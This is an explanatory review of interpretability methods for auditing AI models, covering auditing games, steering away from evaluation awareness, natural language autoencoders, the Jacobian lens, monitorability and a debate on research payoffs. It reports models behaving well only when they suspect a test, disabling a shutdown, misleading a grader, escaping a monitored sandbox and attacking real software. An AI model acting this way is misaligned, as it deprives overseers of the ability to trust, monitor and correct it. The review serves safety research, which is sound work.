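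Related studies don't give internal methods a consistent advantage either. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use certain knowledge while denying that they had it, and prefilling extracted it most effectively in most of their tests. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, Minder and colleagues had more success with internals in 2025. The agent Minder and colleagues built compared a model's activity before and after fine-tuning, and identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than agents that used prompts. But narrow fine-tuning may leave unusually clear traces, and in the title of a 2026 paper, Kempf and colleagues call simple language-model methods "competitive" at comparing models.

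In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute ran an auditing game that tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test. According to a summary by Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

### A test the model recognised, and a shutdown it resisted

The traits in auditing games are artificial. In 2025 Anthropic and Google DeepMind each investigated behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into a commercial model, and only Anthropic needed to examine its model's internals.

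When Anthropic audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, measured misalignment had fallen to 0 per cent. But the model often recognised that it was being tested, and this evaluation awareness might have been the only reason it behaved well. The auditors therefore found a direction in the model's activity that represented being tested and steered the model away from it. The measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8 per cent.

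A black-box auditor would have found this hard. Telling a model that a scenario is real may only make it more suspicious, and writing more convincing scenarios takes work and may still fail. But the auditors didn't need a detailed account of the model's mechanisms, because the simple steering vector that influenced Nanda's team did at least as well as sparse autoencoder features. The audit supports using internals more than it supports the years of work on splitting them into features.

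The model's rate of misbehaviour in real use may also differ from 8 per cent. Steering can have side effects, as Anthropic later saw when strengthening or weakening a single feature in Claude Mythos Preview changed the model's behaviour in unexpected ways. A direction for "this is a test" might also represent some of the model's caution about suspicious requests. Even so, the experiment showed that the 0 per cent rate was not good evidence of safety.

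In Google DeepMind's shutdown study, confusion about instructions turned out to explain behaviour that could have been a sign of a drive for self-preservation. A Gemini model working through a series of tasks learned that its computer would be shutting down, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown so that it could finish. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which was mostly about completing the tasks, and suspected that the model was unsure which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing, the model stopped disabling it.

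Here the written reasoning suggested the explanation, and the researchers could test it by changing a sentence. With Sonnet 4.5, the auditors wanted to change what the model believed about its situation but had no reliable way to do that in words.

### Natural language autoencoders

If a model doesn't write down the reason for something it does, an investigator needs another source of ideas. Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs can provide some, but as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out, researchers still have to interpret their output. A natural language autoencoder produces sentences instead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build it from two copies of the model they want to study, and train them as follows:

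1. They record the model's activity h at one token, usually in a middle or later layer.
2. The activation verbalizer receives h in the place where it would normally receive a word, and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The other copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to work out the original activity.
4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average of ‖h − R(z)‖², where R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt.

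Leaving something important out of a description should make the activity harder to reconstruct, so training should favor descriptions that include it. However, the formula doesn't reward a description for being true, or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. They also checked whether the two copies had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

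The tool helped Anthropic trace a bug during the development of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the verbalizer's descriptions kept mentioning Russian before the message reached the word "vodka", the only obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five such conversations, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual answer long before the model used it. The researchers guessed that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

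Reading the model's answers would have revealed the bug, but not its cause. The descriptions gave the researchers a specific idea about where to look, which they then confirmed in the training data without having to trust the verbalizer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt they would have thought of the right question to ask a tool that only answers questions.

In another case, Opus 4.6 used a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had relied on an answer it had worked out beforehand. References to deception also appeared in the descriptions, but only at the point where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. An attribution graph supported the finding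 that the model had calculated the answer beforehand.

The tool has also found signs of thoughts about grading that a model did not write down. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros, which are shortcuts for repeated commands. It used one anyway and added a line to its program saying that it had not. The descriptions presented the line as a trick to mislead the grader.

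The details that verbalizers invent are usually related to the subject of the text. For a passage about Korea's Joseon dynasty, one produced the false claim that the passage named a particular historical source. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens. They could establish this only for claims about the text, which they could check. Auditors care most about what a model is thinking, and claims about that usually cannot be checked against a known answer.

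### The hidden objective again

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their tool on the reward-pleasing model from the 2025 auditing game. This time an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model. To win, the agent had to show that the model knew its odd habits exploited known errors in reward models.

The agent could win without access to the training data if it had a natural language autoencoder and could chat with the model. In a typical successful run, it got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions from the autoencoder that identified this as a known bias of reward models. The tool also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't help in either case. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the habits.

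This is the clearest case so far of an internal method beating simpler ones on an auditing task, but it has limits. The researchers read the layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias in the same model. At a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual habits but not what connected them. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to credit evidence from internals, because they thought the earlier rules undervalued it. Two of them checked the new rules against their own judgement of 22 reports.

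Ordinary search still worked best when agents could search only the early training text, which contained the invented documents. These agents often found the documents almost immediately, and the new tool gave them no further advantage. They also did better than agents with all the training data, which tended to search the wrong part of it. An auditor with the right documents may not need to look inside the model, but a company might not share its training data with an outside auditor, and the data may not describe the fault clearly.

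A natural language autoencoder takes about 500 tokens to write one description, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about five million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for longer conversations. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from May 2026, divides oversight into audits before release, monitoring during use, and investigations after an incident. Natural language autoencoders suit audits and investigations, where people can choose a few passages to examine. Probes remain more realistic for monitoring everything a model does.

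### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens takes much less compute to run. It comes from another Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), and lists words that the model is more likely to output because of its activity at one point.

Suppose researchers change the activity at one token very slightly. The change passes through the remaining layers and affects which words the model is likely to produce, both there and later in the text. For each layer ℓ, the researchers average these effects over many positions and a thousand prompts:

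J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]  for t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activity in layer ℓ at position t, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's activity at the same position or a later one. To read new activity h, they multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the step that the model normally uses to turn its last layer into scores for words:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

The softmax turns the scores into probabilities, W_U is the model's table for converting activity into words, and norm is a rescaling step. Averaging over many prompts identifies what the activity generally makes the model more likely to output, rather than its effect in a single context.

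*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, illustrates why later words matter. Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model looks up "basketball" as soon as it reads "Jordan", although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. A method based only on the next word can easily miss this.

The lens produced suggestive words in several safety tests. In a scenario that gave Claude an opportunity for blackmail, the words included "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations could bring out hidden bad behaviour. The researchers found "reward" and "bias" in the reward-pleasing model, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code. The lens also showed that a model had recognised some search results as a prompt injection, which is an attempt to slip instructions to a model through the material it reads. The reviewer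 was very impressed and would not have thought of that explanation.

The reviewer considered the lens clearly useful for suggesting explanations and less useful for confirming them. The lens can find only concepts that correspond to a single token, and some of the words it lists will be wrong. The experiment with "fake" and "fictional" is also flawed, because removing those representations makes the model less likely to write the words, and not having written "this is fake" may itself change how the model behaves. The reviewer still thought part of the effect was probably real.

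A reader of the review compared the lens with a very simple black-box method for detecting when a small open model followed hints without saying so. The lens scored 0.746 on new examples, and the black-box method, which uses only how often words appear in the text, scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance. On control examples with nothing to find, the lens scored 0.591, which the reader treated as no better than chance. This is one small test, but more of the evidence for internal tools should come from comparisons like it.

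Anthropic also gave the lens to an auditing agent. According to the review, the lens did moderately better than sparse autoencoders and about as well as natural language autoencoders in some settings, but much worse on language switching and on models that exploit their rewards. Some of the answers counted as correct came from natural language autoencoders, so the comparison could not show whether those answers were true.

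The lens is easy to reproduce. The reviewer's team reproduced several of the results on an open model using 25 prompts, and Anthropic's tests suggest that ten prompts work almost as well as a thousand. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, have since described an improved version that groups similar activity and mostly discards the groups that give noisy readings. They say it finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, but ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

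### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness has become much more common since the Sonnet 4.5 audit. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a UK AISI test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 8 per cent of the situations it believes are real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 96 per cent of tests, it will misbehave in only 0.32 per cent of them. Real models aren't this consistent, and a model can consider that a situation might be a test without acting on the suspicion. But a low rate of misbehaviour in tests becomes less informative as suspicion becomes more common.

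Auditors can often see such suspicion in the model's written reasoning, so they don't always need internals to detect it. Natural language autoencoders are more useful when a model has the suspicion but doesn't write it down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each Opus 4.6 conversation and flagged the conversation if any of the autoencoder's descriptions at those tokens mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5 per cent of conversations in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its own words. By comparison, they flagged 2 of 50 ordinary programming sessions, both about designing evaluations.

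The researchers couldn't directly check what the model believed, so they changed things that should affect its belief. Steering the model towards or away from the idea of a test moved the measure in the expected direction. When they rewrote 11 evaluations to sound more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same in all of them. This is good evidence that the tool detects something related to evaluation awareness. But the rate it produces isn't trustworthy, because it depends on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each description had a one in a thousand chance of mentioning a test by mistake, the tool would wrongly flag about 5 per cent of conversations.

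Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods might work as well. An auditor could ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test, or train a probe to detect when the model suspects it is being tested. They prefer their own tool to asking the model because it might work out the answer only when asked, or might lie. These concerns are reasonable, but the three methods need a direct comparison.

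Black-box monitoring is also getting harder for reasons unrelated to tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous limit was about 6 minutes. The article also reports that newer models were better at leaving a given subject out of their written reasoning when told to, although this was hard to sustain over tens of thousands of words.

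UK AISI also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. But Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 per cent of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps, and UK AISI still considers monitoring useful.

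Written reasoning can also mislead when it is easy to read. In July 2026 Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a UK AISI security test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-ran the scenario, read the model's reasoning and asked it questions (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

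The investigators found this contradiction with black-box methods, which supports Segerie's position. They also recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model thought it was in a simulation, so auditors can learn from a test without first settling what the model believed. But auditors can't rely on Mythos 5's written reasoning to tell whether it believed its excuse, because the excuse is part of that reasoning.

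Growing evaluation awareness therefore strengthens the case for internal methods by weakening the main alternative, but it doesn't make internal methods more accurate. AuditBench used a much weaker model than Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, and the results on Opus 4.6 come from the company that built both the tool and the model. A fair test would give outside auditors a recent model that hides something and recognises when it is being tested, and compare what they find with and without access to its internals.

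### Finding a fault and ruling one out

Most of these results are about finding faults, where investigators can check an unreliable tool's suggestions by other means. False leads therefore mostly waste time, though sometimes a lot of it. In AuditBench, honesty steering often caused models to output false confessions, and the agent then investigated those faults instead of the real one.

Auditing games reveal much less about whether a tool can rule out hidden behaviour in a model. All 56 AuditBench models had a hidden behaviour, and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without a penalty. The scores therefore don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model, or how confident anyone should be when it finds nothing.

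In the blackmail evaluation, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the natural language autoencoder detected this suspicion less often than reading the model's text did. The 50 sampled tokens usually didn't include the short passage where the model wrote this, and the tool's descriptions didn't mention a test even at tokens right beside it. If the model had suspected a test without writing so, an auditor relying on the tool could have concluded that it had no suspicion.

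A verbalizer may be unable to describe some faults. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model may be unable to put the trigger for a hidden behaviour into words, even when mechanistic methods can detect it. Steering may also miss faults. If a model still behaves well after auditors suppress its recognition of tests, it may be safe, or it may still recognise tests in a way the steering vector did not affect.

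## Whether research must name its payoff in advance

People who agreed on every auditing score could still disagree about whether researchers must say, before they start, how their work will make AI safer. Segerie wanted researchers to plan backwards from the catastrophes they hope to prevent. Richard Ngo thinks that asking for such plans drives people away from the most valuable research.

### Electricity, Galileo and superconductors

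In a 2023 comment on Segerie's critique, Ngo argued that big breakthroughs open up possibilities that people can hardly imagine beforehand. He gave the examples of trying to describe the uses of electricity before anyone knew what it was, and of Galileo trying to justify astronomy by its practical value. He thought interpretability looked like the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, and that this was reason enough to do it. When Segerie asked what should guide the choice of research instead, Ngo recommended working on deep problems with fascinating phenomena, especially where researchers get rapid feedback from reality.

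Segerie replied that this "proves too much". Almost any project might lead to an unforeseeable discovery, so that possibility can't help anyone choose between projects. He thought people had to examine each agenda's difficulties and weigh its likely benefits against its harms. Ngo answered that he had given specific reasons, and that a standard rejecting them would have ruled out almost all great science.

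The historical examples are weaker than they look. Galileo did promise practical uses when he offered Venice the telescope for spotting ships and later proposed using Jupiter's moons to find longitude. Christopher Potts of Stanford, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives a longer list of fields once considered irrelevant, including number theory before modern encryption and theoretical physics before the atomic bomb. But such lists contain only the successes. Suppose 90 of the 100 most important fields once looked useless, and so did 8,910 others that never became important. A field that looks useless would then have a 1 per cent chance of becoming important.

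The superconductor reply in the same thread is harder to answer, because it accepts that curiosity-driven research is valuable. In 2023 many people were excited about LK-99, a supposed room-temperature superconductor, and someone had suggested that understanding how superconductors work would make them easier to mass-produce. The commenter objected that physicists may never find a satisfactory theory, and that even with one they could spend decades failing to design a useful material. Manufacturers can also make progress by trial and error, or with a different kind of theory. A production manager could therefore reasonably ask for fewer microscopic explanations and more study of how the materials behave. Mechanistic interpretability likewise produces one kind of explanation, and designing a safe network may need another. Ngo therefore needs a reason to expect mechanistic explanations to help,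 though the analogy doesn't show that they are the wrong kind.

Another commenter compared empirical work on controlling very powerful AI to medieval attempts at perpetual motion, which continued until a sound theory showed that such machines were impossible. The comparison assumes that control is impossible too. Another critic complained more modestly that people had been making similar arguments for interpretability for more than seven years, with too few successes for the effort involved.

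### Newton, Darwin and the two-week limit

Ngo returned to the argument in December 2025, in a comment on Google DeepMind's case for pragmatic interpretability. He objected to choosing research by its theory of change, its expected impact or its chance of proving useful within ten years. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before inventing their theories, how those theories would change the world. He still considered interpretability and agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason) to be almost the only robustly good parts of AI safety.

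One reply was that curiosity had driven most AI progress and so had helped create the danger. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had tried to understand cognition, and that the field set this goal aside when deep learning gave researchers scores to improve. He admitted that such an explanation is easy to fit to the past.

Google DeepMind's team had anticipated some of Ngo's criticism. It wrote that basic science without clear milestones "feels like fumbling in the dark", but accepted that undirected exploration might produce the most important insights. Its members agreed that some of the field should do this work but disagreed about how much. They expected too many researchers to choose it anyway, because researchers enjoy it. The team thought it was easier to persevere with a great idea than to identify one. Researchers can treat the team's two-week limit as a check-in and continue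 if they see progress, or try a different approach to the same problem. The team would allow more time for work on new network designs.

The team also lets researchers choose a test after they have found something, so they don't have to predict the discovery or its use. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were studying why models make things up when they came across features that seemed to show whether a model knew facts about a particular person or thing. They could steer with these features to make a model invent an answer when it would normally say "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to a simple question. The team found this convincing partly because the search that found the features had nothing to do with refusing to answer.

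However, the team's experience also supports having a goal early. When it read transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro, it found the work much more productive once it had decided what to look for. It then searched for strange behaviour and signs of evaluation awareness, and found both, including a model that wrote that its trust in reality was fading. The gain in productivity is only the team's impression, since nobody ran the same search with and without a goal.

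### Exploring first and testing at the end

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic leaves more room for curiosity. Its members start with a question or an odd behaviour and try whatever seems interesting until they understand it. The Sonnet 4.5 audit began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards treating its situation as real use, and the steered model blackmailed people more often.

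Google DeepMind's account of this project shows why a measurable task can be useful for checking research but harmful to optimize for. If the researchers had searched for the vector that produced the most blackmail, they might have found one that just made the model behave worse, and the resulting rate wouldn't have measured how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. They could safely aim to suppress the model's recognition of tests, but that goal didn't narrow the choice of vector enough. Several vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning tests without causing blackmail, so the researchers had to keep exploring to understand what was happening. Exploration carries a similar risk, because researchers who stop once blackmail appears are also selecting for it. They therefore need controls, such as steering with random directions of the same strength.

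The team's project on the assistant character ran well past a two-week limit. Google DeepMind thinks the team can spend that long partly because it sees new models early, when there is plenty left to find, so someone studying an old public model has less reason to expect the same success. Lindsey's example also gives only limited support to research without a stated benefit, because the team explores settings, such as the internals of new leading models, that Google DeepMind considers useful for several reasons.

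### Three claims about payoffs

People on both sides often treat three claims as one: that nobody can predict the payoff of research, that researchers don't need to state one, and that they don't need to test whether the research is making progress. Newton could not have predicted communications satellites, but he could check his theory against the observed orbits of the planets. So someone can accept that payoffs are unpredictable and still expect researchers to test their progress.

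*Dmitry Vaintrob's shortform* takes a position close to Ngo's. Vaintrob wants alignment and interpretability research to concentrate on understanding more things, because nobody knows what researchers will come to understand or how governments and companies will use it. He doesn't want researchers to write a plan from scratch for how, say, work on creativity in image models will save the world.

| Defender | Is the payoff unpredictable? | Can researchers start without stating one? | Can they do without tests of progress? |
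|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo | Yes, for the most important breakthroughs | Yes | No; he wants rapid feedback |
| Vaintrob | Largely | Yes | He doesn't say so |
| Potts | Often, judging by history | Yes | No; the field needs concrete wins |
| Lindsey | He doesn't say so | Yes, within a useful area | No; a task can provide a final check |
| Gao | No; better debugging is one | Gao states several anyway | No; feedback is essential |

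Shah, who bet on new abilities without predicting which ones, also wanted researchers to try their tools on practical tasks. None of these people defends research that nobody can test. That weakens Segerie's objection, because requiring rapid feedback rules out many projects. But it doesn't answer the superconductor reply, because research can pass every test of understanding and still produce the wrong kind of understanding.

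### Can anyone judge progress without an application?

ARC, the Alignment Research Center, has a precise test of understanding that involves no practical use. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. To pass, researchers have to calculate a network's accuracy from its weights, without running it on examples. Their estimate must be at least as precise as one from random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. With n random samples and a true accuracy of p, the average squared error of sampling is

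p(1 − p) / n

For a network with 95.3 per cent accuracy, 10,000 samples give a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points.

ARC easily passed this test on a network with 10 parameters. It worked out with a handful of calculations that the network makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. Measuring that rate would have taken tens of thousands of samples. ARC roughly matched sampling on a network with 32 parameters. It failed on one with 432, although it had worked out what several neurons do, including one that approximately tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Researchers can still improve on a network without fully understanding it. ARC used what it had learned to build a larger network by hand that reached 99 per cent accuracy, compared with 95.3 per cent for the trained one.

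Some readers took up the challenge and found further patterns in the 432-parameter network. ARC asked one of them to turn the findings into an estimate of the network's accuracy, which would mean deducing the patterns from the weights instead of observing them. Jacob Hilton's *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (August 2026) still described matching sampling as a surprisingly difficult target.

These tests can show that an explanation is right, but not that it matters. In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, Sam Marks separates the worry that an insight is illusory from the worry that it is trivial, and argues that a practical task helps with both. If a method solves a problem that other methods can't, its insights are less likely to be either. Marks accepts toy problems, as long as the goal doesn't itself refer to interpretability and the other methods get a fair chance.

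Marks's example shows how hard a fair comparison can be. The task was to train a classifier to recognise people's professions from their biographies, using labelled examples in which profession and gender always went together. Marks and colleagues found the parts of a language model that seemed related to gender and removed them, which made the classifier rely less on gender. Marks later learned that deleting gendered words from the biographies worked about as well. The interpretability method might still do better on a task where deleting words fails, but nobody had shown this.

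Marks also imagines Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, explaining his work to the head of AT&T. A commenter thought the theory's elegance was the best sign that it would be useful far beyond telephones. Marks disagreed, arguing that a single successful application is better evidence because much elegant mathematics has no known use. After several applications, elegance might be a better guide to whether there will be more.

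Barez, Haklay and colleagues set a stricter standard in a position paper, judging interpretability by whether its insights lead to concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research. ARC's calculations would earn little credit by that standard so far. Stephen Casper took a milder position on the podcast AXRP (2023), asking for a mix of basic science and engineering. He thought safety researchers did too much basic science, and that practical applications would help show whether the field was making progress.

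*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a December 2025 response to both the ambitious and the pragmatic camps, proposes a measure of progress that falls between these positions. Researchers would train an AI assistant on tasks that require knowledge of another model's internals, such as predicting what happens when someone changes that model's activity. More accurate predictions would count as progress even without a practical use. Because an assistant could predict well without anyone understanding the model, the post suggests making the assistant pass its information through a short list of concepts that people can read.

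### Time and alternatives

The value of an unplanned discovery depends partly on when advanced AI arrives. Suppose a slow, exploratory project has a constant yearly chance of producing a useful result and takes ten years on average to do so, while a quick project takes two.

| Time until advanced AI | Slow project pays off in time | Quick project pays off in time | How much more valuable the slow project must be |
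|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 26% | 78% | 3 times |
| 10 years | 63% | 99% | 1.6 times |
| 30 years | 95% | Almost 100% | 1.05 times |

Short timelines favour the quick project, but not if the slow one might produce something ten times as valuable. Ngo could argue that great discoveries are worth that much, but that multiple is hard to estimate with much confidence if nobody can predict how the discoveries will be used. AI could also shorten the wait, as one defender of the ambitious programme hoped in a comment on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. If AI systems made research five times as fast, three years would produce as much research as fifteen do now, and the slow project's chance would rise from 26 to 78 per cent.

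The dispute also concerns what researchers could work on instead. Segerie thought that misuse and gross negligence could cause a catastrophe soon, so he wanted more people working on governance first and was willing to return to alignment later. Ngo agreed that the community neglected other kinds of research, but thought many people chose interpretability because they saw nothing else as promising.

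Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full-time on reverse engineering. Google DeepMind's team wants the next researcher to choose something more practical, but finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse engineering is overcrowded. If 20 people left, that effort would shrink by 10 to 20 per cent. So moving one researcher may be justified even if moving 50 is not.

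## Whether a long list of aims protects the agenda from refutation

Refuting a research agenda is different from refuting a claim about a neural network. An experiment can show that it is false that probes built from sparse autoencoder features work better on unfamiliar prompts. But "more researchers should work on interpretability" is a claim about how to use scarce effort, so to refute it a critic has to compare interpretability with whatever else those researchers could do.

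A method can be useful and still get too much effort. When Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, it considered them powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but not useful enough to justify the amount of work the field was putting into them. Conversely, a programme whose claims have mostly failed may be worth researchers' time if every alternative looks worse.

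No experiment could count against the claim, listed in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, that understanding AI systems is bound to help. Segerie replied in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that money and people are limited. He later told a commenter that the question was what one more hour of interpretability research achieves compared with an hour of other research. That is the right comparison, but he offered little evidence about what the other research would achieve.

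### How much protection a list gives

Suppose each of 20 routes has a 5 per cent chance of reducing the risk from AI, and they succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. If critics show that five of the routes, a quarter of the list, are hopeless, that chance falls by only ten points, to 54 per cent.

Now suppose that every route needs the same breakthrough, such as a way to explain nearly everything in a model. The breakthrough has a 10 per cent chance of happening, and if it does, each route has an independent 50 per cent chance of working. Each route still has a 5 per cent chance overall, so someone rating the routes one by one would notice no difference. But the chance that at least one works is now 0.1 × (1 − 0.5²⁰), or just under 10 per cent. Evidence that halves the chance of the breakthrough also halves the chance that any route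 works.

| What happens | Total if the routes are independent | Total if they share a breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 64% | 10% |
| Critics find a separate flaw in each of five routes | 54% | 10% |
| Five routes get a full trial and all fail | 54% | 0.3% |
| The breakthrough proves impossible | Does not apply | 0% |

Five failures in a row would happen only one time in 32 if the breakthrough were possible, and would be certain if it weren't. The failures therefore lower the chance of the breakthrough from 10 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. This assumes that the trials are over. If researchers tried the five routes too early, the failures are much weaker evidence.

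Seven entries on the 2022 list share a condition of this kind, because they need an explanation complete enough to show that nothing dangerous is missing:

- auditing, if the purpose is to clear a model for release
- cooperation between rival developers who want proof of each other's safety
- norms that require such proof
- regulation that requires it
- checking each stage as a model helps to train its successor
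- the strong version of using a tool in training, where the tool is so good that a model can't learn to fool it
- Tao Lin's idea of favouring models whose behaviour has a short explanation

Training AI systems to interpret other AI systems might supply the missing explanation, but it is another attempt at the breakthrough and doesn't help much if the breakthrough is impossible. One commenter on Segerie's critique expected any detailed account of a very capable model to be too complex for people to follow, so that they would need an AI to interpret the account, another to interpret that interpretation, and so on.

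Thirteen of the entries don't require complete understanding. If they are independent and the other seven share the 10 per cent breakthrough, the total is 54 per cent, and it falls only to 49 per cent if the breakthrough proves impossible. On these assumptions, the list protects the field well against the failure of the ambitious programme.

However, most of the other 13 share the weaker condition that the tools must reveal something true that easier methods would miss. Segerie's broadest claim, "better without it", challenges nearly all of them on this condition, so a long list gives little protection against it. The entry that Nanda's discussion group rated highest, general help for alignment research, may be unable to succeed independently. Segerie accepted it as valid but thought it depended on the success of the other entries.

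Some entries may also repeat others. Nanda warned that they overlapped substantially, and Segerie answered six of the 20 largely by referring to his answers to others. If those six add nothing and the other 14 are independent, the chance that at least one works falls from 64 per cent to 51 per cent.

Even with an accurate total, a funder wouldn't know how much difference additional researchers would make. If ten new people raised each independent route from 5 to 5.2 per cent, the total would rise by about 1.5 points. If the routes instead depended on the same breakthrough, and those ten people raised its chance from 10 to 10.4 per cent, the gain would be 0.4 points. The funder would also have to ask whether they could have done more elsewhere.

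Supporters can also add aims to the list. One commenter on Nanda's post called the whole field a test of the list, in which some theories would fail and people might discover others. If supporters add a new 5 per cent route each time one fails, the total stays at 64 per cent however many fail. Some possible additions could also succeed without making any dangerous model safer. Amodei points out that lenders can't use opaque models for mortgage decisions where the law requires an explanation. Segerie's own favourite theory of impact was outreach, because interpretability is so good at attracting technical people to AI safety.

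### What Popper and Lakatos would ask

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about how far people may adjust a theory to save it. Karl Popper, one of the most influential of them in the twentieth century according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, wanted a clear line between science and everything else. He held that a theory is scientific only if someone can specify an observation that would prove it wrong. He thought that good theories make risky predictions and pass the tests, and that scientists should not add an assumption to a refuted theory just to rescue it.

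The philosopher Imre Lakatos objected that this rule would condemn some of the best science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives the example of Copernicus, who argued in 1543 that the Earth goes round the Sun. If it does, nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones during the year. Nobody detected this shift until 1838, long after astronomers had rightly accepted the theory.

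Lakatos therefore judged a whole sequence of theories, which he called a research programme. Its supporters share a hard core of central claims that they refuse to give up. The hard core usually predicts nothing by itself. Newton's laws don't tell an astronomer what the night sky will look like without further assumptions about the positions and masses of the planets. These assumptions form a protective belt around the core. When a prediction fails, the logic is as follows:

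1. If the hard core and the protective belt are both true, astronomers will see a certain thing.
2. They don't see it.
3. So something in the core or the belt is false.

Logic doesn't determine which part to give up, and supporters normally change the protective belt. Lakatos thought this was legitimate as long as the programme was progressive, meaning that its new versions predict surprising facts and some of these predictions come true. Edmond Halley, for example, used Newton's theory to predict when and where a comet would return, and it returned as predicted. A programme is degenerating if it predicts nothing new or its new predictions keep failing. Lakatos's example was Marxism, whose supporters had expected the first socialist revolution in the most industrial country and explained only afterwards why it had happened in Russia.

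Interpretability's hard core is the claim that trained networks contain structure people can understand, and that understanding it will help make AI safer. The protective belt includes the claims that features are directions, that sparse autoencoders can find them, and that probes built from those features will be more robust. When such probes did worse than ordinary ones on unfamiliar prompts, researchers could blame the autoencoder, its training data or the assumption that harmful intent is a combination of simpler concepts, without concluding that networks are impossible to understand.

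By Lakatos's standard, the scientific part of the core has had some successes. Google DeepMind points out that if a single direction in a model's activity controls refusal, removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests, and it does. The representation of the board in the Othello model is another success, because a rival theory, the neural tangent kernel, gave no reason to expect it. Under that theory, what neurons detect is essentially fixed from the start of training, and commenters on Segerie's critique pointed out that neurons able to detect an Othello position would be extremely rare at that stage.

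Segerie had objected that interpretability mostly explains things people have already noticed. Lakatos would at first have agreed that this earns a programme no credit, but he later accepted an amendment under which a known fact counts if no rival predicts it and the programme's core was not built to explain it. For example, Einstein's theory of gravity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. An explanation of grokking would earn credit in the same way if it followed from a theory developed for something else, but not if researchers built it by studying grokking.

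None of this supports the practical part of the core. Lakatos was judging theories meant to be true, and a programme could predict many surprising facts about networks without making any network safer. Evidence for the practical part has to come from safety work, where the results are much more mixed.

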